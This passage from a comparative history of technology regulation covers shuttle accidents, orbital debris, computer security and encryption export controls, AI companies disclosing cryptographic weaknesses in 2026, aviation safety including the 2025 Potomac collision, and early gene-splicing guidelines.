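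No outside regulator oversaw the safety of NASA's astronauts either. The 1984 Act does not cover the government's own launches, so NASA wrote the space shuttle's safety rules, checked its own compliance and decided when to fly. The night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials challenged the warning and the company's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew members. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, but the programme lost two in 135 flights.

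The presidential commission on the accident told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office, but safety staff still depended for their funding on the programmes they were checking. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage from military satellites or telescopes, but managers refused, and another seven astronauts died during re-entry on 1 February. The investigation board found that NASA's earlier reforms had not met the commission's intent, and cited the Navy's reactor programme as a better model because it had kept technical authority separate from responsibility for schedules and budgets.

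Both shuttle accidents happened in public, and outsiders explained them within seven months. Although the state led the shuttle programme, it did not hide the accidents as it had hidden the releases from weapons work at Hanford. But publicity was not enough to fix the problem, because after *Challenger* nobody outside NASA could make the agency carry out the reform or ground the shuttle until it did.

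### Debris in orbit

American rules on orbital debris depend on who owns the satellite, although a fragment of metal can destroy another satellite regardless of who left it there. NASA wrote guidelines for its own missions in 1995, and the government adopted standard practices for all its agencies in 2001. Private satellites need a radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which used its licensing power to adopt general debris rules in 2004, more than forty years after satellites came into use.

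The US government's own practices allow a satellite to stay in low orbit for up to 25 years after its mission ends. In 2022 the FCC cut the limit for the satellites it licenses to five years, starting with those launched after 29 September 2024. It doesn't license federal satellites, so private operators now have a shorter deadline than NASA or the Air Force. In October 2025 the FCC proposed a complete rewrite of its satellite licensing rules, mainly to speed up approvals.

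In 2023 the FCC made the television company Dish pay $150,000 for breaching its satellite licence. The licence required Dish to move an old satellite 300 kilometres above its working orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and Dish left it only about 120 kilometres above.

States have done far worse without paying anything. China blew up one of its own weather satellites in January 2007 to test a missile, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Russia's test in November 2021 created about 1,500 and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules. The United States and India have destroyed satellites too. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are supposed to consult others before doing anything that might cause harmful interference, but there is no penalty if they don't. In April 2022 the United States promised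 to stop destructive missile tests against satellites, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same. China and Russia voted against the resolution, which is not binding.

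## Computing and cryptography: technologies that passed from states to firms

Computing also began in government projects such as the ENIAC, but companies took the lead before anyone had written safety rules for the machines they sold. Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, passed from states to firms too. The US government wrote binding rules for cryptography, but used them to stop strong codes from spreading.

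### How companies took over computing

Eckert and Mauchly's company sold its next computer, the UNIVAC, to the US Census Bureau before building one, at a fixed price well below its development cost. The company ran short of money, and the office-machine maker Remington Rand bought it in 1950. The bureau accepted the first UNIVAC in March 1951 and used it on the 1950 census. The UNIVAC was firm-led because the company had chosen the design and went on to sell the machine to other buyers.

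In the 1950s, IBM built the computers that tracked bombers from radar signals for SAGE, the Air Force's air-defence network. SAGE and a guidance computer for the B-52 bomber brought in more than half of IBM's computer revenue during the decade. In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of machines for businesses and laboratories, on which it spent about $5 billion of its own money. The government's share of American companies' microchip sales fell from 100% in 1962 to 37% in 1968.

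Early computers needed little more security than a locked door. That changed in the 1960s, when people began sharing computers through terminals. A Defense Department panel led by Willis Ware of RAND warned in 1970 that existing technology could not protect secrets on a computer that people without security clearances could also use.

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, in 1983. A computer security centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wrote the criteria. The centre also tested and rated products.

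The lowest rating, D, went to products that failed to qualify for a higher one. A C2 system had to require each user to log in separately and had to record what each user did. A system in the B range also had to label files by secrecy and stop users from copying secret material into less secret files, even files they owned. For the top rating, A1, the designers had to use formal mathematical methods to show that their design enforced the security policy.

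A company that didn't sell to the government could ignore all of this. A 1987 policy required federal agencies to have C2 protection by 1992 on shared systems that held sensitive information, but a company whose product fell short risked only losing a sale. The Orange Book therefore worked much like a funding condition, except that it applied to purchases instead of grants.

Government security ratings for computer products might have worked well in 1962, when the government was the only buyer of integrated circuits. By the 1980s most customers were businesses, and few of them would pay extra or wait for a rated product. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, spent much of the decade on a system meant to earn an A1 rating and cancelled it in 1990 for lack of buyers. Evaluations also took so long that products could be out of date by the time they were rated. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5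 got its C2 rating in 1995, after the company had released a newer version, and the rating covered only a computer with no network connection.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. At the time the network mostly connected universities, military sites and research companies. The worm guessed weak passwords and exploited flaws in common software. Morris had programmed it to install itself one time in seven even on machines that seemed to have a copy already, so copies piled up until the machines stopped working. By the usual estimate, it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network.

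The Defense Department's research agency responded within weeks by paying Carnegie Mellon University to set up an emergency team, CERT, which warned users about flaws and coordinated repairs but couldn't force software makers to fix anything. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 law against computer intrusion and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Nobody punished the makers of the flawed software, much of which came from the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley had developed it with Defense Department funding, so the government could have made security a condition of that funding years earlier.

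Morris's father was chief scientist at the NSA centre that published the Orange Book. The government had people who understood the danger, but they had no authority over most of the computers at risk.

In Leung's model, major laws tend to follow a well-publicised failure. This failure made national headlines, yet no law on software makers followed. Companies did change their habits when customers became frightened. After two damaging worms in 2001, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. But companies didn't ask for binding rules that would have made their competitors do the same.

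### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the first law to set security rules for nearly all hardware and software sold in a large market. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, it entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of the duties start later. The timetable of the European Commission has three main dates:

- **11 June 2026:** the rules on the bodies that will assess products began to apply.
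- **11 September 2026:** manufacturers had to start reporting security problems.
- **11 December 2027:** the whole Act applies, including the requirements for how companies design and maintain products.

A manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, with a final report due within a month. The rules cover products ranging from baby monitors and smartwatches to apps.

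The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that products on sale before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt from the design rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The reporting duty covers these older products too, even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. However, the manufacturer has to report only what it knows and need not search its old products for flaws.

The Act meets most of the tests of enforceability. It binds every commercial manufacturer that sells covered products in the EU, wherever it is based. National authorities enforce it, and some products that are especially important for security may need an outside assessment before sale, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. Penalties include recalls and fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts products developed exclusively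 for defence or national security, so it has the same gap as the EU AI Act.

In the 1990s several governments merged the Orange Book with European and Canadian schemes to create the Common Criteria, a shared method for evaluating security. The European Commission plans to let some manufacturers use certificates based on the Common Criteria as evidence that they comply with the Act. Security evaluations, which companies once sought to win government orders, would then help them comply with a law that isn't limited to government suppliers.

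### An 81-year lag

The regulatory lag for computing depends on which rule ends it. All the lags below start from December 1945, the ENIAC's first working use.

| Rule | Year it took effect | Whom it binds | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's Data Act | 1973 | Anyone in Sweden keeping personal records on a computer | 28 |
| Orange Book | 1983 | Companies selling secure systems to the US government | 38 |
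| California's law on connected devices | 2020 | Makers of internet-connected devices sold in the state | 75 |
| Britain's product security law | 2024 | Makers of connected consumer devices sold in Britain | 79 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 2026 | Makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU | 81 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, in full | 2027 | The same manufacturers | 82 |

Sweden's law protected privacy more than safety. Medical and aviation regulators also set rules for software in their fields decades ago. For software in general, 81 years is the fairest figure, though it exaggerates the delay, because outsiders had few ways to do harm through a computer in a locked room with no network. Even measured from the Morris worm, the delay is 38 years.

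Timing explains much of the difference from nuclear power, where the US government required licences before companies entered the industry. In computing, companies had taken over before the main danger appeared. By the time of the Morris worm, a licensing law would have had to cover a huge industry and millions of machines already in use.

Liability did little to make up for the lack of safety rules. Software companies wrote licences in which customers gave up most of their rights to sue, and courts were often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. A flaw could also harm people who had never bought the product. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in 2001 that companies had good commercial reasons to ship insecure software. In a market where most people want whatever everyone else uses, the first product to become popular tends to win, and its maker can add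 security later.

Another obstacle was that software has no simple equivalent of a radiation limit. A flaw can go unnoticed for years, and a program that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. The European Act deals with this partly by regulating what companies do, such as reporting and repairing flaws, instead of requiring flawless products.

Computing might not have had rules any earlier if governments had kept the lead. They might have protected their own machines and left everyone else's unprotected, as the US government did with the Orange Book. Cryptography gives more reason to doubt that they would have protected the public, because governments had an interest in being able to read other people's communications.

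### A secret discovery at GCHQ

For about 25 years after the Second World War, the signals agencies of a few governments did nearly all the serious research on codes and published almost none of it. Until the 1970s, users of every published system had to agree on a secret key before they could exchange messages, which was difficult for people who had never met.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that people could exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, together with a method much like Williamson's. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology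 developed RSA, a more general version of Cocks's method.

RSA relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Suppose Alice picks the primes 3 and 11. She publishes their product, 33, and another number, 3, as her public key. To send her the number 4, Bob works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

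The 7 is her private key. She chose it because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the 7 too. Splitting 33 is easy, but real keys commonly use products more than 600 digits long.

GCHQ acknowledged its discovery only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then public-key methods were protecting purchases on the web, because academics had rediscovered them and companies had sold them. It is therefore hard to say who led, since Britain's government made the breakthrough but the public got no protection from it while only the government had it.

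### The Data Encryption Standard

American banks and businesses needed encryption of their own by the early 1970s. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for proposals and chose an IBM design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The standard was compulsory only for federal agencies protecting unclassified data, but banks adopted it too.

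The NSA advised IBM on the design of DES. According to a declassified agency history, it helped IBM strengthen DES against mathematical attacks but also tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that a government could afford a machine that tried them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours.

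The suspicion that the NSA had also planted a hidden weakness was wrong. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way of attacking codes, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. An IBM designer later revealed that his team had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. The agency had made American bank transfers safer but left other codes open to an attack their designers did not know about.

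### Voluntary review and export controls

Academic cryptography alarmed the NSA, which had no power to stop professors from publishing. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to an engineering society that presenting such work to foreigners could break the law on arms exports. The government also imposed secrecy orders on a few patent applications and withdrew some of the orders after protests. In 1981 a group that included NSA staff and academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. Some did, but they could refuse to make changes.

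Export controls carried real penalties. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed the same kind of licence to sell it abroad as to sell a weapon. From 1992 the department quickly approved mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A machine as fast as the one that broke DES could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced one version with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for foreigners.

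The government described these controls as a matter of safety, with some justification. Intelligence agencies read foreign messages to find out about planned attacks, and the police tap phones to catch kidnappers and drug dealers. Strong encryption makes both harder. But it also protects medical records, payments and dissidents, so rules that kept encryption weak made many people less safe. The regulatory lag is hard to interpret here because the binding rules came early but restricted a protective technology instead of making its builders more careful.

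Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys once meant for export, because programmers had left the old option in their software for years after anyone needed it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. It would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key, much stronger than DES, but the government would be able to decrypt them. Each chip had its own built-in key, which the manufacturer would split into two parts, depositing one with each of two government agencies. Police with legal authorisation to tap a call could collect both parts and decrypt it.

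The administration made the chip voluntary and hoped to create a market by buying Clipper phones itself. The Defense Department had tried a similar approach with the Orange Book, and it worked even less well for Clipper. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, so outsiders couldn't test it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a product whose keys the American government held, and criminals could use something else.

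In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the part of the system that gave the police access. A chip worked only if it received a block of data identifying the key, but the check on that data was only 16 bits long, which allows just 65,536 possible values. A user could try made-up blocks until one passed, and then use strong encryption that the police couldn't unlock. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones, and officials dropped the plan within a few years.

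### How the controls ended

Encryption software was easy to copy, and the rules on exporting it became hard to defend. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1994 the State Department allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a textbook containing printed code but refused to let him export the same code on a disk. PGP's supporters later printed the code of a newer version in books, exported them legally and scanned the pages back into a computer.

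Foreign companies also supplied encryption that export controls kept American companies from selling abroad. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies could argue that the controls were costing them sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over the controls, which required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written. A trial judge ruled that computer code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges sided with him. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government began allowing companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength after a technical review.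 That April, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but no court made a final ruling on whether the old controls were constitutional.

The lawsuits probably mattered less than pressure from business and foreign products, since the government had already loosened the rules several times while its lawyers were defending them. Later in 2000, NIST chose a replacement for DES after an open international competition. Two Belgians designed the winner, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and in 2003 the US government approved it even for top-secret information.

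The export controls on encryption bound every American exporter and carried criminal penalties, but they failed because the government was trying to contain code rather than physical equipment. Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI that is easy to obtain but could do great harm, and suggests using the rules for genetic engineering instead.

### The weaknesses AI companies found in 2026

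In the 1970s, signals intelligence agencies were years ahead of everyone else in cryptography. By 2026, private AI developers were finding cryptographic weaknesses and reporting them to the government. At first they published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately shortened version of AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

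The next findings did concern cryptography in use. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of it, but said they did not see "an immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to make public and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

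The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a better-written program won't remove them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that can also withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The companies reported that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) also expressed confidence in those standards, but it had assessed research that Anthropic had reported, and its statement didn't mention the undisclosed findings. British officials confirmed that the discovery exists and saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

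So far the government has relied on advice and on its power over its own systems. The NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their switch and to remove several encryption methods that the government hasn't approved for such use, some of which are common on the web. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't say anyone has broken those methods. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027.

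Telling the government first gives defenders time, but the NSA has an interest in exploiting weaknesses as well as repairing them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about these particular weaknesses, and notes that only people with access to classified information could say. There is no public evidence that it did, but the possibility is not far-fetched, since the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis for some 16 years before academics published it. Soghoian wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government on the matter.

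The NSA may soon revive something like its old review of academic papers. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the agency had proposed security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a first look for itself at significant findings (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). They also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research.

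A request to three companies can stop far more research than a request to professors could in 1981, because few organisations have AI models this capable. An unpublished weakness is also easier to contain than encryption software that thousands of people already have. But the NSA can't pause research in other countries, where someone could find the same weaknesses independently, just as Diffie and Hellman came up with GCHQ's idea on their own. One of the sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

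## Aviation and biotechnology: technologies led by private inventors, universities and firms

Private inventors led the development of the aeroplane and university scientists led the development of gene splicing, although governments bought many early aircraft and paid for much of the biology. Both technologies had binding safety rules decades sooner than computing did, largely because some of the people building them asked for rules. Aviation's rules took longer to arrive than biotechnology's but covered far more of the dangerous work.

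### The Wright brothers and their first customers

The US War Department gave Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aeroplane, which fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903. Nine days later Orville and Wilbur Wright, who made bicycles for a living, flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, after spending roughly $1,000 of their own money. Counts of past inventions credit the aeroplane to the Wrights and leave out Langley's government-funded failure.

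The first practical use of airplanes probably came in October 1911, when Italian pilots scouted enemy positions in Libya. Governments became the main customers during the First World War. American factories built about 14,000 aircraft, and in 1917 the government pressed rival manufacturers to share their patents so that production could expand. After the war the Army cancelled most of its orders and sold surplus training planes for a few hundred dollars each. Many went to barnstormers, pilots who toured the country performing stunts and selling short rides.

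### Why companies asked for regulation

In most American states, anyone could carry passengers without a licence or an inspection. Connecticut had passed a licensing law in 1911, but few other states followed, and their requirements differed, even though a pilot might cross several states in a day.

Barnstormers' crashes hurt the companies that wanted to run regular services, because frightened passengers avoided all aeroplanes. Insurers couldn't easily tell careful operators from reckless ones, so they charged high premiums or refused cover, and banks were reluctant to lend for aircraft that nobody would insure. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that insurers supported, set up a register of aircraft and pilots in the early 1920s, but reckless operators could stay out of it. A compulsory federal licence would reassure insurers and passengers, and would spare companies from following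 a different law in each state.

The Post Office had already shown that regular flying could be much safer. It had carried mail in its own aircraft since 1918, inspected them frequently and required pilots to pass medical examinations. By estimates from the time, its deaths per mile were a small fraction of the barnstormers'. Better equipment and marked routes explain part of the difference.

President Calvin Coolidge, who generally disliked regulation, signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, calls the law a triumph of Coolidge's political skill. According to the FAA, today's aviation regulator, industry leaders had urged him to act because they believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal help.

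William MacCracken, a lawyer and former military flight instructor who helped write the Act, became the first regulator. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the rules he issued on 31 December 1926 required aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce to have a licence and an identification number, and their pilots and mechanics to be licensed. Anyone who failed to apply by 1 May 1927 faced a $500 fine. MacCracken offered the first pilot's licence to Orville Wright, who no longer flew and declined it, so MacCracken took it himself.

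These rules came roughly 15 years after the first practical use of aeroplanes, and seven years after Britain began licensing pilots and aircraft. A pilot who flew only for pleasure, or only within one state, still did not need a federal licence unless state law required one. But the rules covered the companies most likely to fly paying passengers long distances, and breaking them carried a penalty.

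The history supports the prediction that liability and frightened customers can lead firms to ask for binding rules. Software companies had less reason to ask, because they faced few lawsuits and because a flaw in a program is much easier to overlook than an aeroplane crash.

The government remained close to the industry it regulated. In 1930, a few months after leaving office, MacCracken chaired meetings between the postmaster general and the large airlines about who would get air mail routes. Three of the airlines received most of the contracts. Smaller operators complained of favouritism, and the Senate held MacCracken in contempt when he refused to testify.

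### From one office to separate bodies

The U.S. Congress' *1926 Air Commerce Act* gave the secretary of commerce a duty "to foster air commerce". The secretary's Aeronautics Branch therefore promoted the industry, licensed it and ran its navigation beacons. It also investigated crashes, including the one that killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, in Kansas in March 1931, as Johnson recounts. The Branch had approved the wooden-winged aircraft, and it changed its explanation of the crash several times before grounding other aircraft of the same type.

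The conflict of interest was even more obvious in 1935, when an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. Commerce Department investigators mainly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's own navigation equipment and management. Congress created an independent Air Safety Board in 1938. President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it two years later and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules and awarded routes.

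By the 1950s several bodies shared responsibility for US airspace. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, one wrote the civil safety rules while another enforced them and directed civil traffic. The armed forces ran their own operations. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. In April and May 1958 military jets hit airliners near Las Vegas and over Maryland, killing 61 people in total. That August Congress created the agency now called the FAA and put it in charge of the airspace that civil and military aircraft share.

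A separate accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), opened in 1967 and became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. It can demand evidence and publish what it finds, but it can't make anyone follow its recommendations. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

That was 70 years after the first federal Act. Nuclear power got a separate regulator after only 20 years, so private leadership in aviation did not bring one sooner. The FAA still isn't completely separate from what it regulates, because it employs most of the country's air traffic controllers.

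### How much safer flying became

In 1930 about 28 passengers died for every 100 million passenger-miles on scheduled American airlines. The rate fell to about 3 by 1940 and about 1 by 1950. In 2025 the rate was below 0.01, despite the deadliest American air accident since 2001. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22.

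Better machines account for much of the improvement in air safety. All-metal airliners replaced wooden ones in the 1930s, and jet engines later proved far more reliable than piston engines. Airlines would have bought many of these aircraft even without safety rules, because they were also faster and cheaper to run.

Rules matter more for equipment that airlines would otherwise put off buying. In 1986 a light aircraft hit an airliner over Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. Congress then required large airliners to carry a system that gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, with a final deadline of 1993. No large American airliner had another fatal mid-air collision until 2025. Such collisions were already rare, so the system can't account for all of that record.

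Barnett also found that passengers in the riskiest group of countries were more than 30 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group, although airlines everywhere fly much the same aircraft. Some of the difference comes from wealth, which pays for better airports and training. A substantial share probably also comes from rules, mainly because they make every airline adopt precautions that investigators learned from one airline's crash.

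Rules that bind everyone can still fail if inspectors depend on the company they oversee. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two employees had misled the FAA about the software. In 2020, Congress tightened supervision of company staff who do the agency's work.

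### The 2025 collision near Washington

Military aircraft remain largely outside the civil system. The armed forces approve their own aircraft, qualify their own pilots and normally investigate their own accidents. On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Because the jet was civilian, the NTSB investigated and published its findings. By contrast, the widows of men killed in the 1948 bomber crash went to court but never obtained the Air Force's findings there.

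Since 2020, aircraft in the busiest American airspace have had to broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. The rules did not require ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and can show pilots the traffic around them. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains that military aircraft are exempt from broadcasting on sensitive government missions. The helicopter in the collision was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight, but its crew did not have to broadcast because the Defense Department considered its route and landing sites sensitive.

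The crew probably tried to broadcast anyway. Shortly before flying down the Potomac, they switched the transponder to a mode that should have sent the broadcast, although Army procedure was not to change modes in flight. The transponder sent nothing because its settings were wrong, and they had probably been wrong since the Army installed it in April 2023. Inspectors later found wrong settings on other helicopters in the same battalion.

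The NTSB found that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision. Controllers could see the helicopter on radar, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast. The more important failures were in how the FAA and the Army managed the airspace. The FAA had placed a helicopter route so close to one runway's approach path that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit could pass about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above that limit. Controllers also relied heavily on helicopter pilots to spot and avoid airliners, even at night.

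Several other protections failed in the last 20 seconds. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The jet's collision-warning system alerted its crew to nearby traffic but could not issue a command to climb, because its designers had disabled such commands below 900 feet to prevent false alarms.

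The FAA and the Army had both missed years of warnings. Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on the two routes along the river came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Controllers had proposed moving the route after a near miss in 2013, but FAA managers did not act. The Army didn't monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots near Washington had filed no reports of near collisions. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

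The airline, which federal rules required to have a formal safety management system, also overlooked the danger, but it lacked access to some of the FAA's most useful data. The FAA had that data and supervised its own controllers through an internal office. This is good evidence that government operators can neglect hazards when no outsider can compel them to act, although the crowded airspace would have been dangerous under any operator.

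The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army. It estimates that an ADS-B In system could have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB had pressed for such equipment for years, but in November 2024 the FAA again declined to extend its requirements.

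### Changing the military exemption

The annual defence act was the first law passed in response. It was signed on 18 December 2025 (Wilson's *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025)) and restricts military helicopter training within about 30 miles of Washington to aircraft that warn others of their presence. The defence and transportation secretaries can waive this for national security, or if they find no risk to commercial flights, and need to notify Congress only of waivers longer than 30 days (Roll Call's *NDAA makes exceptions on DC military flight restrictions* (2025)). Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, objected that the law did not require ADS-B Out (AIN's *National Defense Act Undermines DC Airspace Safety* (2025)).

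A stricter bill, the ROTOR Act, passed the Senate unanimously that month. The Pentagon had supported it but withdrew its support the day before the House voted in February 2026, citing unspecified costs and security risks, and the bill failed (OPB, *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support*, 2026). The House passed its own version in April. By mid-November, negotiators had agreed on the civilian requirements but were still discussing the military ones (Walsh, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026).

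Negotiators reached a deal on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying most federal officials would no longer qualify for the exemption, but special missions still would, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). Outside auditors would check how agencies used the exemption. Civil and military aircraft that must already broadcast would also need ADS-B In by the end of 2031. The deal was not yet law, but its sponsors expected to attach it to a year-end spending bill, according to JC Post's *Moran celebrates safety reform deal to prevent another DC midair collision* (2026).

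### Gene splicing and the Asilomar meeting

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, made the first recombinant DNA molecule in 1972 by joining DNA from two viruses. One of the viruses can cause tumours in rodents, and Berg had put off inserting its genes into gut bacteria after another scientist warned him of the danger. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, put spliced DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Many laboratories could soon use their method.

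In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stronger containment for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing a few kinds.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities like those used for the deadliest germs. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments, such as splicing in genes for powerful toxins.

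The guidelines came quickly, three years after Cohen and Boyer's experiment and six years before American regulators approved the first gene-spliced medicine, human insulin. Regulation therefore preceded practical use, unless laboratory research counts as practical use. Scientists could move quickly because they knew one another, nearly all depended on the same few funders, and no large industry yet stood to lose money.

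### Rules for grant holders

The 1976 NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were a condition of funding. A university that wanted NIH money for this research had to set up a committee to check that its scientists complied, and could lose its grants if they did not. Later revisions covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for it, including privately funded projects. The guidelines did not bind companies that received no such support.

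Enforcement of the NIH's rules depended mostly on colleagues. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had approved it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. The public found out months later from a journalist. But when Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's permission, the NIH took away some of his grants.

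Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, and other companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. From 1980 the NIH offered to review companies' plans while protecting their trade secrets. Companies had good reasons to take part, because an accident could have led to harsher laws and they would later need regulators' approval to sell their drugs. Early biotechnology had an unusual amount of the sustained agreement on norms that Vermeer identifies as important in governing technologies.

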